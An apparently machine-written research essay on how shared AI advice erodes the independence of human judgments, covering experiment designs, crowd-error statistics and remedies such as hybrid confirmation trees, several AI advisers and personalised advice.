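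Participants had to answer questions about how the numbers were produced before they could start, but many in the second group still treated the averages as separate estimates. Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 in this group and 0.05 in the other, on a measure that is close to zero when people use the information correctly. Each group had 47 people. Higher payments hardly helped, with a median of 0.65. Most people either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost entirely, and those with stronger cognitive skills were more likely to account for it correctly.

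Participants struggled mainly with noticing the overlap rather than with the arithmetic. The neglect essentially disappeared when they had only two numbers to combine. The vast majority also gave the right answer when they saw both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference.

These experiments used numbers from computers, so they don't show how people judge agreement among AI users. But the laboratory task was easier, because participants knew which numbers included A's estimate and how much weight it had. Someone whose three colleagues all recommend the same decision may not know that they asked the same AI. Even if she does, she can't correct for its influence without knowing how much each of them relied on it.

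## How would one test an AI interface for lost independence?

To test an interface directly, one could give every user in one group the same AI answer, give users in another group different answers of equal quality, and compare the accuracy of each group's average final answer. The interface here means how users receive the AI's answer, such as whether it comes with reasons or appears before they have thought about the question. Published experiments include most parts of this test, but it is hard to find one that combines them with real users.

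### The procedure

1. Choose questions with numerical answers that nobody can look up yet, such as figures that a statistics agency will publish next month. Draw them at random from a longer list before seeing the AI's answers.
2. Collect a pool of AI answers to each question by asking one model many times or by asking several models.
3. Ask every user for a first answer to every question, without AI.
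4. Randomly assign each user to one of three groups. The *no-AI group* reconsiders its first answers without help. For each question, the *common-answer group* sees a single answer drawn at random from the pool. In the *separate-answer group*, each user sees an answer drawn for her alone from the same pool.
5. Ask for final answers, without letting users see each other's.
6. Once the true figures are known, compare the groups' individual accuracy, error correlation and crowd error.

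The no-AI group answers twice because people may improve just by thinking again. Users stay in one group throughout because experience with an AI can affect later work without it. In *Tool and Trainer?*, trainees who had used the AI on earlier scans were more accurate on later scans they diagnosed alone.

Users answer privately because seeing other people's answers would add a second kind of influence. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model people who judge a news story one after another, seeing an AI's verdict and earlier users' judgments. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's own impression, a first user who weighs the evidence correctly follows the AI whatever her own impression is. The next user therefore learns nothing new from her judgment and follows the AI too. A test that showed users earlier answers couldn't separate the influence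 of those answers from that of the AI answer they all share.

### Why the two AI groups should match

Suppose each group has 500 users and the other figures match the earlier model: first answers have an error of 10, AI answers have an error of 6, and users give the AI's answer a weight of 0.3. Assume for now that users share no bias and that the errors of the answers in the pool are independent.

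| | No AI | Common answer | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Individual squared error | 100 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Standard deviation of final answers to a question | 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Crowd squared error | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

Every user in the two AI groups has the same chance of seeing any answer in the pool, so the quality of the advice is the same for both. Random assignment makes the users comparable. The only planned difference is whether users see the same draw or separate draws, so a difference in crowd error beyond what chance would produce must come from sharing an answer.

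The match holds only on average. If the common answer to a question happens to be bad, everyone in the common-answer group does worse on it. Over 40 questions, this luck gives the group's individual squared error a standard error of about 0.7. A difference much larger than that would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as non-random assignment.

An experiment on AI agents shows how a group's behavior can change while each member's behavior looks the same. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes groups of four copies of a model. Each copy decided, without communicating, whether to participate in a task, and the group's penalty grew as the share of participants moved away from one third. Each prompt contained a random identifier, and two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tended to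 participate when the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of its range.

When each copy had its own identifier, the penalties were close to what independent random choices would produce. When all four copies had the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent choices. The average penalty was more than three times what independent choices would produce. Measuring only how often individual copies participated would not have revealed the problem, because the average rate stayed the same.

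### How many questions?

The common-answer group's average contains one AI error per question, however many users see it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the precision of the measured crowd error depends almost entirely on the number of questions:

| Questions | Expected crowd squared error | Standard error | Range that would contain 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
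| 40 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 2.0 to 5.0 |
| 160 | 3.3 | 0.37 | 2.6 to 4.1 |

With 40 questions, increasing the group from 500 users to 5,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.75 to 0.73. More generally, when all participants answer the same questions, recruiting more of them improves the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit set by the questions.

Researchers often plan the number of participants rather than the number of questions. Schoenegger and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,148 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in individual accuracy between groups. That calculation didn't establish how many questions they needed to measure crowd error.

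Asking each person 40 questions is feasible. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) completed 50 prediction tasks with AI advice, and those in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* completed 32 rounds after four practice rounds. To cover 160 questions, a researcher could give each user a random 40. About 125 users per group would then answer each question, instead of 500. The total number of answers would stay the same, but the standard error would fall from 0.75 to about 0.41.

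One could also divide the common-answer group into smaller crowds and give each crowd a different answer. Ten crowds of 50 would provide ten draws per question, and with 40 questions the standard error would be about 0.3. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) uses a similar design, with people in separate "worlds" that develop their own trends. It had only four worlds per condition, which made statistical conclusions difficult, and it cites a recommendation of 50. Extra crowds would not help with errors shared by the whole pool, because every crowd would receive them.

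### When users already share a bias

Real users probably share some errors before they consult the AI, which makes the comparison much noisier. With a shared bias of 8, as in an earlier example, the crowd's squared error would be about 64 without AI, 34.7 with a common answer and 31.5 with separate answers. Sharing an answer still adds 3.2 to the error, but with 40 questions the standard error of that difference rises to about 3.3. The AI's error adds to the users' bias on some questions and offsets it on others, so the difference between the groups varies widely.

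A researcher can remove most of this noise by subtracting the separate-answer group's average from the common-answer group's average on each question. The users' bias is the same in both averages, so it cancels. The mean of the squared differences would be about 3.4, of which 0.2 would come from users' individual errors. Subtracting that leaves 3.2, with a standard error of about 0.8.

This calculation doesn't require the true answers. But the researcher still needs to report crowd error, even if it is less precise, because a large movement could make the crowd more accurate if the AI's errors tend to offset the users' bias.

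### The closest published designs

Atwell and Twyman come closest with human participants, because they compared crowds with no decision aids, with randomly assigned aids and with chosen aids. They define the *information effect* of a set of aids as the crowd's expected squared error without aids minus its expected squared error with randomly assigned aids. The equivalent here is the no-AI group's expected squared error minus the separate-answer group's.

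The experiments' aids differed in information and quality, so a group that shared one aid might not match the random-assignment group on individual accuracy. Each experiment also had only one main quantity to estimate, so there was only one shared error for each aid.

Two other studies use simulations to compare shared and varied advice. Lu and colleagues used data from people judging news stories and found that giving users different AI signals helped preserve the information in their judgments. Fügener and colleagues simulated personalised advice. Neither team gave one real group a common answer and another group separate answers that were equally accurate. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, combines theory and an experiment to study the average of AI-assisted experts' forecasts.

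### Separate answers can share errors

If the pool comes from one model, or from rival models with similar training, separately drawn answers will still have errors in common. Based on the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Error correlation between answers in the pool | Crowd squared error, common answer | Crowd squared error, separate answers | Difference |
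|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.40 (models from different families) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With copies of one model, the difference shows less than a third of the loss of independence. In an extreme case, Ezaki and colleagues gave the copies different identifiers that began with the same timestamp. About 95% of the copies participated instead of a third, because the part of the identifier that affected their decisions was the same.

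To correct for this, a researcher can measure the correlation within the pool and divide the difference by one minus that correlation. For copies of one model, the difference is 1.04 and the correlation is 0.68, so the corrected estimate is 1.04/0.32 = 3.25, which is close to the full loss. Jo and colleagues show that excess agreement depends on the null model, so the estimate should use the AI's actual errors instead.

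The no-AI group provides another comparison, because its average contains none of the AI's error. But the difference between it and the common-answer group combines the harm from shared error with the benefit of correcting users' existing bias. A researcher needs this comparison to see whether the AI helps the crowd overall, and the other to see how much sharing an answer reduces the crowd's accuracy.

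### First answers may change what people do

Someone who has written down an answer may stick to it more than someone who asks the AI straight away. Many people probably don't record an estimate before they open a chatbot, so the test could make users look more independent than they normally are. If the weight on advice were 0.3 in the test but 0.5 in ordinary use, the crowd squared error would be 3.3 in the test and about 9 in ordinary use.

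The researcher can check this by letting a random half of each group skip the first answer. Calculating the weight a person gives to advice normally requires her first answer, but the researcher can estimate the average weight in the separate-answer group without it, because members of that group see randomly different numbers. If users who see a figure 10 units higher give final answers 3 units higher on average, their average weight is 0.3. The researcher can then compare the two halves on weight as well as accuracy.

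### Conversations differ

Giving participants a fixed answer is easy to control, but it isn't how people use chatbots. In Schoenegger's experiment, participants could send up to 25 messages, and the researchers set the temperature to 0.8 to resemble ordinary chatbots. Two people assigned to the same assistant could therefore receive different figures, or receive the same figure and get the assistant to change it.

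A test could fix the position that the AI defends and leave the conversation free. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered a question and then heard from an assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Some could talk with it, while others only saw a message described as a hint. An interface test could likewise secretly give the AI an answer from the pool to defend, either the same one for every user or a separate one for each. Comparing the conversation and hint versions would show whether talking to the AI makes users more or less dependent on its answer.

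The analysis should compare users by the group they were assigned to, not by what the AI told them, because the AI's answers depend partly on what each user said to it. It should also include people who ignored the AI. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded 161 of their 1,152 recruits, some for failing an attention check and others for not using their assistant. That makes sense for measuring an assistant's effect on people who use it, but a real crowd includes people who don't use one, and their errors are less likely to follow the AI's.

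A fourth group could use the product exactly as its provider offers it. This group's result would show how much of the loss occurs in practice, when answers vary by chance and with each user's wording.

### Questions can favour the AI

If the questions come from a public test that was in the AI's training data, the AI will make few mistakes and sharing its answers will look harmless. A researcher who picks questions that the AI gets wrong will overestimate the harm. Questions about future events have no answers to memorise, and drawing them at random from the kind of questions users ask also avoids selecting for the AI's mistakes.

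The number of AI mistakes matters especially for yes-or-no questions. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get about eight of 40 questions wrong. If the majority of a large group always follows the AI, the group's measured accuracy has a standard error of about six percentage points, or about three with 160 questions.

A test result also applies only to the model tested. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) compares two deployments in which workers used the AI in nearly the same way, and attributes the difference in outcome to the AIs' capability. Replacing the model behind an interface may therefore change the result even if users behave as before.

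### What to report, and what would count

A report on such a test should include:

- individual error, weight on advice and error correlation for each group
- crowd error for several crowd sizes, since advice that harms a crowd of 500 may help a committee of ten
- the error correlation between answers in the pool
- margins of error that allow for a different sample of questions as well as a different sample of users
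- the results for each question, because one question can dominate an average.

The researcher should also decide in advance how to put different questions on a common scale, for example by dividing each question's errors by the spread of its first answers.

The clearest evidence against an interface would be if individuals became more accurate in both AI groups, but the common-answer group had a higher crowd error than the other two groups. The interface would then be helping individual users while making the average of their answers worse, and comparison with the separate-answer group would show that bad advice wasn't the cause.

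An interface passes the test if the crowd's error is lower when its members see a common AI answer than when they have no AI. The committees in *Tool and Trainer?* whose members used the AI while diagnosing meet this standard, at least for groups of three. An interface can pass even if sharing an answer does some harm, as in the example with a shared bias of 8.

Testers should state beforehand how large an increase in crowd error would matter, and pass the interface only if the margin of error rules out an increase that large. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a test with six questions could easily miss a serious loss. Lower dispersion alone shouldn't count against an interface, because dispersion falls about as much when people see separate AI answers as when they all see the same one. Testers must also consider individual accuracy, because an interface that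 persuaded everyone to ignore the AI would fully preserve their independence.

### Questions without known answers

For policy and moral questions, a researcher can measure how far an AI moves a whole group, though she can't measure crowd error. She prepares a case for each side of each question. In the common group, she tosses one coin per question to choose which case the AI presents to everybody. In the separate group, she tosses a coin for each user. A third group discusses an unrelated topic with the AI.

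Suppose hearing a case moves a typical user 0.2 standard deviations toward its side, about as far as the opinionated writing assistants moved their users. Individual users would move equally far in both groups. The common group's average would also move about 0.2 standard deviations toward the side the coin chose, while the separate group's average would barely change because its users move in opposite directions.

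The researcher can therefore report both the shared shift and how often the common group's majority matched the side picked by the coin toss. For closely divided questions, a figure near 50% would count in the interface's favour, while a figure near 100% would mean that the coin toss was determining the group's conclusion.

The number of questions also matters, because some cases are more persuasive than others. If the typical shift was 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between questions, the average shift over 40 questions would have a standard error of about 0.03. To study one question closely, the researcher could instead have two common groups hear opposite cases. Half the difference between the groups' averages would be the average influence of the two cases on that question.

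Assigning the AI random sides tests how easily an interface can move its users together, but not which way the real AI would move them. To test that, another group could discuss the same questions with the ordinary product. If that group's average opinion moved on many questions compared with the group that discussed something else, the product would be causing a shared shift, though the test couldn't show whether the new opinions were better or worse.

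Participants may also keep opinions they formed because of a random assignment. In the experiments with biased autocomplete suggestions, explaining the bias afterwards didn't undo its effect. Before participants leave, researchers should at least tell them how they assigned the sides and show them the opposing case.

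## What keeps conclusions independent without giving up the AI's help?

The best-supported remedies keep people's judgments separate from the AI's answer until someone combines the two. Others change the advice by offering a choice of aids, several AIs at once, or recommendations tailored to each user. Most of these remedies require someone to do extra work or accept a less accurate answer, and often someone else benefits.

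### Judging separately

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and breaks the tie.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They reused ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments about skin lesions, deepfake videos, news headlines, criminal rearrest and other subjects. They used the answers of people who had judged without AI to calculate what every possible pair would have decided in a tree. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

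The difference comes from how the two procedures settle disagreements between the AI and the first person:

| | Share of all cases | Person with advice ended up right | Tiebreaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. Tiebreakers confirmed correct AI answers twice as often, but they rejected wrong ones in only 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people with advice. With two options, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right, so people who rarely change their answers will reject most wrong AI answers. A tiebreaker has to find the right answer afresh, on a case that may be hard for everyone. The tree still did better overall because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the first person. From the figures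 in the table, the tree gained about 7.8 percentage points on disagreements where the AI was right and lost about 4.3 on those where it was wrong.

That is a good trade for a single decision, but trees that use the same AI fail to catch more of its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, trees were 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone.

In the earlier image example, the AI is right 80% of the time, people alone are right 65% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Suppose many organisations judge the same image with the same AI and then vote. The table assumes that people who see the AI's advice accept its right answers and its wrong answers at the same rates as in the study.

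| | One decision | One decision when the AI is wrong | Vote among very many decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| Person with advice | 72% | 52% | nearly 100% |
| Tree | 79% | 42% | 80% |

A tree corrects a wrong AI only if both people are right, which happens 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). A tree is the most accurate way to make a single decision, but because it corrects a wrong AI less than half the time, a vote among trees repeats all of the AI's mistakes. A vote among the people's separate answers would avoid this, so organisations that use trees should keep those answers and share them along with the final decisions.

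The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In an earlier paper on six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a vote among three people. They also showed that the tree helps less when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Explaining the AI's advice usually didn't make people as accurate as the tree. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people working alone got right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreakers were little better than chance.

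These results were calculated from past data, and a live trial could turn out differently. For example, a tiebreaker might guess that the AI had disagreed with a colleague, or either person could quietly consult a chatbot before answering.

### Letting people choose their aids

A crowd can also keep its errors varied if its members rely on different sources of help. In both the inflation and the candy experiment, the crowd's average was more accurate when people chose their own decision aids than when the same aids were assigned at random. Atwell and Twyman call this effect *metawisdom of the crowd*.

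| Crowd squared error | Inflation | Candies |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 2.75 | 30,685 |
| One aid, assigned at random | 3.47 | 3,422 |
| One aid, chosen by the user | 1.38 | 1,508 |
| One or more aids, chosen by the user | 1.01 | 2,293 |
| Only people assigned the best aid | 0.04 | 283 |

But letting people choose an aid did much worse than giving everyone the best one, which also produced far smaller individual errors. Variety is therefore mainly useful when nobody knows beforehand which aid is best. In the inflation experiment, the best aid was the Federal Reserve summary, but only 51 of the 290 people who could choose one aid picked it.

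The candy experiment shows that a poor aid can help a crowd. Of the 400 people who each chose one of three aids, 44 picked a picture of the bowl with a ruler for scale. They guessed 311 on average, far below the true count of 488, while users of the other two aids guessed too high. Without those 44 people, the crowd's average would have been about 553 instead of 527, and its squared error would have nearly tripled. Their low guesses offset the others' high ones, although the experiment paid bonuses only for individual accuracy.

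A choice between chatbots would probably add less variety than a choice between these aids, because rival models share many of their errors.

### Mixing people and models

Another way to add variety is to combine people's unaided answers with those of several models. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were genuine. Half of the headlines had been altered by swapping groups, such as men and women. People had judged the same headlines in an earlier study.

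The models were right 61% of the time on average and the people 55%, but the models' errors overlapped much more than the people's. The Q-statistic measures this overlap, with 0 meaning independence and 1 the maximum. It averaged 0.86 within groups of models, 0.39 within groups of people and 0.55 within mixed groups. The Q-statistic differs from error correlation, so these figures can't be used in the formula for the effective number of judgments.

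| Crowd | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models chosen for high test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and models with high test scores | 67.8% | 81.3% |

When all members had equal weight, adding people to randomly chosen models lowered accuracy slightly. Crowds of people and models did best when an algorithm learned how much weight to give each member on each type of headline. The algorithm had to learn from headlines with known answers, so an organiser without them can't use it.

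The people in this study hadn't consulted the models. If they had, their answers would have added less variety to the crowd. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now, and people may add less to a crowd of much more accurate models.

### Showing several AIs at once

Someone worried about relying on one AI might ask three. *More Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which 348 people saw advice from one, three or five AIs about whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. The advisers were *decision trees*, simple programs that sort cases using a series of questions about them, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each adviser was right on 70% of the cases, though not always the same ones.

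People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. Five advisers didn't improve accuracy further. Larger panels didn't clearly make people rely on the AIs more, but agreement within a panel did. The table shows what people did when they initially disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

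| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched when the panel split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Relying more on a unanimous panel was partly sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often. But the researchers had picked advisers whose predictions varied. Rival chatbots share more of their training data, so their agreement may be weaker evidence that they are right, yet users may find it just as convincing.

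If everyone saw the same panel of AIs, a unanimous mistake could spread further than one AI's mistake. The experiment didn't measure crowd error, and each participant saw a different random panel. But suppose 64% of people were right at first, the average across the tasks. At the switching rates for the income task, only about 13% of people would still be right after a unanimous panel contradicted them. A single dissenting AI might limit this effect. In panels of five, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task.

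The extra advice takes users more time and sometimes confuses them. When panels of five split 3–2, people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks, and advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

### Tailoring the advice

Advice can also vary because users' situations differ. Fügener and colleagues' simulated groups avoided the harm from AI advice when the advice was personalised. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 research teams to explore when this might work in research.

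Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about its methods, such as which animals to test a drug on. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that works for one team may not work for another. The AI can advise on only ten of the decisions. In each round, a team may look at its most successful neighbour's methods, try changing one decision on its own, or ask the AI. The team adopts a change only if its results improve.

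Fazelpour and colleagues compared three kinds of AI with having none, running each configuration 1,000 times:

- The *uniform* AI recommends the choices of whichever team is currently doing best.
- The *randomised* AI recommends the choices of a random team from the top tenth.
- The *personalised* AI recommends the one change that would help the team most, given its other decisions.

The uniform AI reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. It improved final results only when teams used it moderately and its ten decisions had little to do with the other ten. Otherwise, teams settled too early on a method that was merely good, or wasted rounds on advice that didn't suit them. Among teams that could evaluate 15 of the 20 decisions themselves, early gains often turned into losses.

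Randomising the advice helped only under the same narrow conditions, because a team whose other decisions were unusual still received a recommendation that didn't suit them. Personalised advice helped under a much wider range of conditions. When teams used it sparingly, their methods were as varied as without AI, or slightly more varied.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism works under stated assumptions and which of them it depends on, but not how large the effect would be among real scientists. Here the personalised AI had complete information about each team's methods and the true effect of every change. A version that sometimes made random recommendations did only slightly worse. But bad advice only wasted the teams' time and never misled them, because they recognised immediately whether a recommendation helped, whereas people who ask an AI for a conclusion often can't tell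 whether it is right.

The simulation also measured how well the teams' methods worked on average, which isn't the same as the accuracy of their pooled conclusions. In nearly all runs, the teams eventually agreed on one method anyway.

Personalisation could also mean telling users what they want to hear. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that it may strengthen people's existing biases or polarise them, and their model includes neither effect. To support independent conclusions, personalisation would need to draw on what a user knows about her own case and ignore which answer she would prefer. She would have to tell the AI what she knows, and a research institute would have to document practices that its staff know but have not written down.

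### Correcting the average afterwards

An organiser who pools people's answers can leave everyone free to use the AI and correct for it later. The simplest method is to ask for each person's answer before she sees the advice. In the earlier model with 1,000 users and a weight on advice of 0.3, the crowd's squared error would be:

| What the organiser uses | No shared bias | Shared bias of 8 |
|---|---|---|
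| Final answers | 3.3 | 34.6 |
| First answers | 0.1 | 64.1 |
| Best mix of first answers and the AI's answer | 0.1 | 23.1 |

Using only the answers people give before seeing the AI's works poorly if they share a large bias that the AI could correct. Adding the AI's answer to these first answers once, with a suitable weight, does at least as well as using either the first answers or the AI-assisted ones alone, whether or not people share such a bias. To choose the weight, the organiser needs past questions from which to estimate how large the crowd's bias and the AI's errors usually are.

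If nobody recorded first answers, the organiser can estimate their average. Suppose the final answers average 56, the AI's answer was 70, and users gave it a weight of 0.3. The estimate is then (56 − 0.3 × 70)/0.7, or 50. It is sensitive to the weight, rising to 52.5 if the true weight was 0.2 and falling to 46.7 if it was 0.4. The organiser also has to know what the AI told people, which is difficult when their conversations differ.

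Recording who consulted which model helps too. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 users asked the AI and 100 didn't, and nobody shares a bias. The average of all 1,000 answers has an expected squared error of 2.7, compared with 1.0 for the average of the 100 unaided answers. Reducing the AI users' total weight from 90% to 23% gives the lowest expected squared error, about 0.8. In practice, people who avoid AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so the organiser should check these weights against past questions.

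Some existing methods for weighting people's judgments would make the problem worse. Berger and colleagues note that when no record of past accuracy exists, similarity to other people's decisions can indicate accuracy, because accurate people tend to agree on the right answers. But users of one AI also agree with each other when it is wrong, so giving more weight to people who agree would amplify its mistakes.

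Direct evidence for these corrections among people who use AI is thin.

### Who bears the cost?

| Remedy | What the individual user gives up | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Advice before judging, and the final say if she and the AI disagree | The organisation that employs the second person |
| Varied aids | Accuracy, if she doesn't have the best aid | Anyone her decision affects |
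| Several AIs | Time, and sometimes confidence | Whoever pays for the extra models |
| Personalised advice | Information about her situation | The institution that documents it |
| First answers | The time and effort of thinking before asking | The organiser who collects and combines the answers |

A user who cares only about the accuracy of her own answer has little reason to rely less on the AI for the crowd's sake. In the model without shared bias, suppose all 1,000 users give the AI's answer a weight of 0.74, which is best for each of them individually. If one user stopped consulting the AI, her expected squared error would rise from 26.5 to 100, while the crowd's would fall by only about 0.04, from 19.5. Fazelpour and colleagues raise the possibility of a "tragedy of the commons", in which each researcher gains from asking the AI but the community loses the variety it needs. Their simulation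 doesn't test this, because each team's success depends only on its own methods.

Asking people for their answers before they consult the AI avoids most of this conflict. A user can still follow the AI's advice in her own decision, while the organiser uses her first answer. But she has to give that first answer honestly, and paying people for accuracy would tempt them to consult the AI secretly beforehand. An organiser could instead pay for how much each answer improves a combined estimate that already includes the AI's answer, so that copying the AI would earn nothing.

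Giving people different AI aids is harder to justify than adding a second reader in a confirmation tree. If a health service gave some doctors a less accurate diagnostic aid to keep their errors varied, the aid's extra errors would harm those doctors' patients, most of whom would gain nothing from a better average across hospitals. With a second reader, the hospital pays for the extra work and the patient being diagnosed gets the more accurate decision.

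It seems fair to make whoever uses a pooled answer responsible for keeping it accurate. A forecasting site or a statistics agency can do that because it collects the answers itself. When millions of people ask a chatbot about a policy before an election, nobody records what they thought beforehand or can discount the opinions that came from the same model. The company that runs the chatbot could vary its answers between users, but customers want the best answer, and a competitor could offer it.
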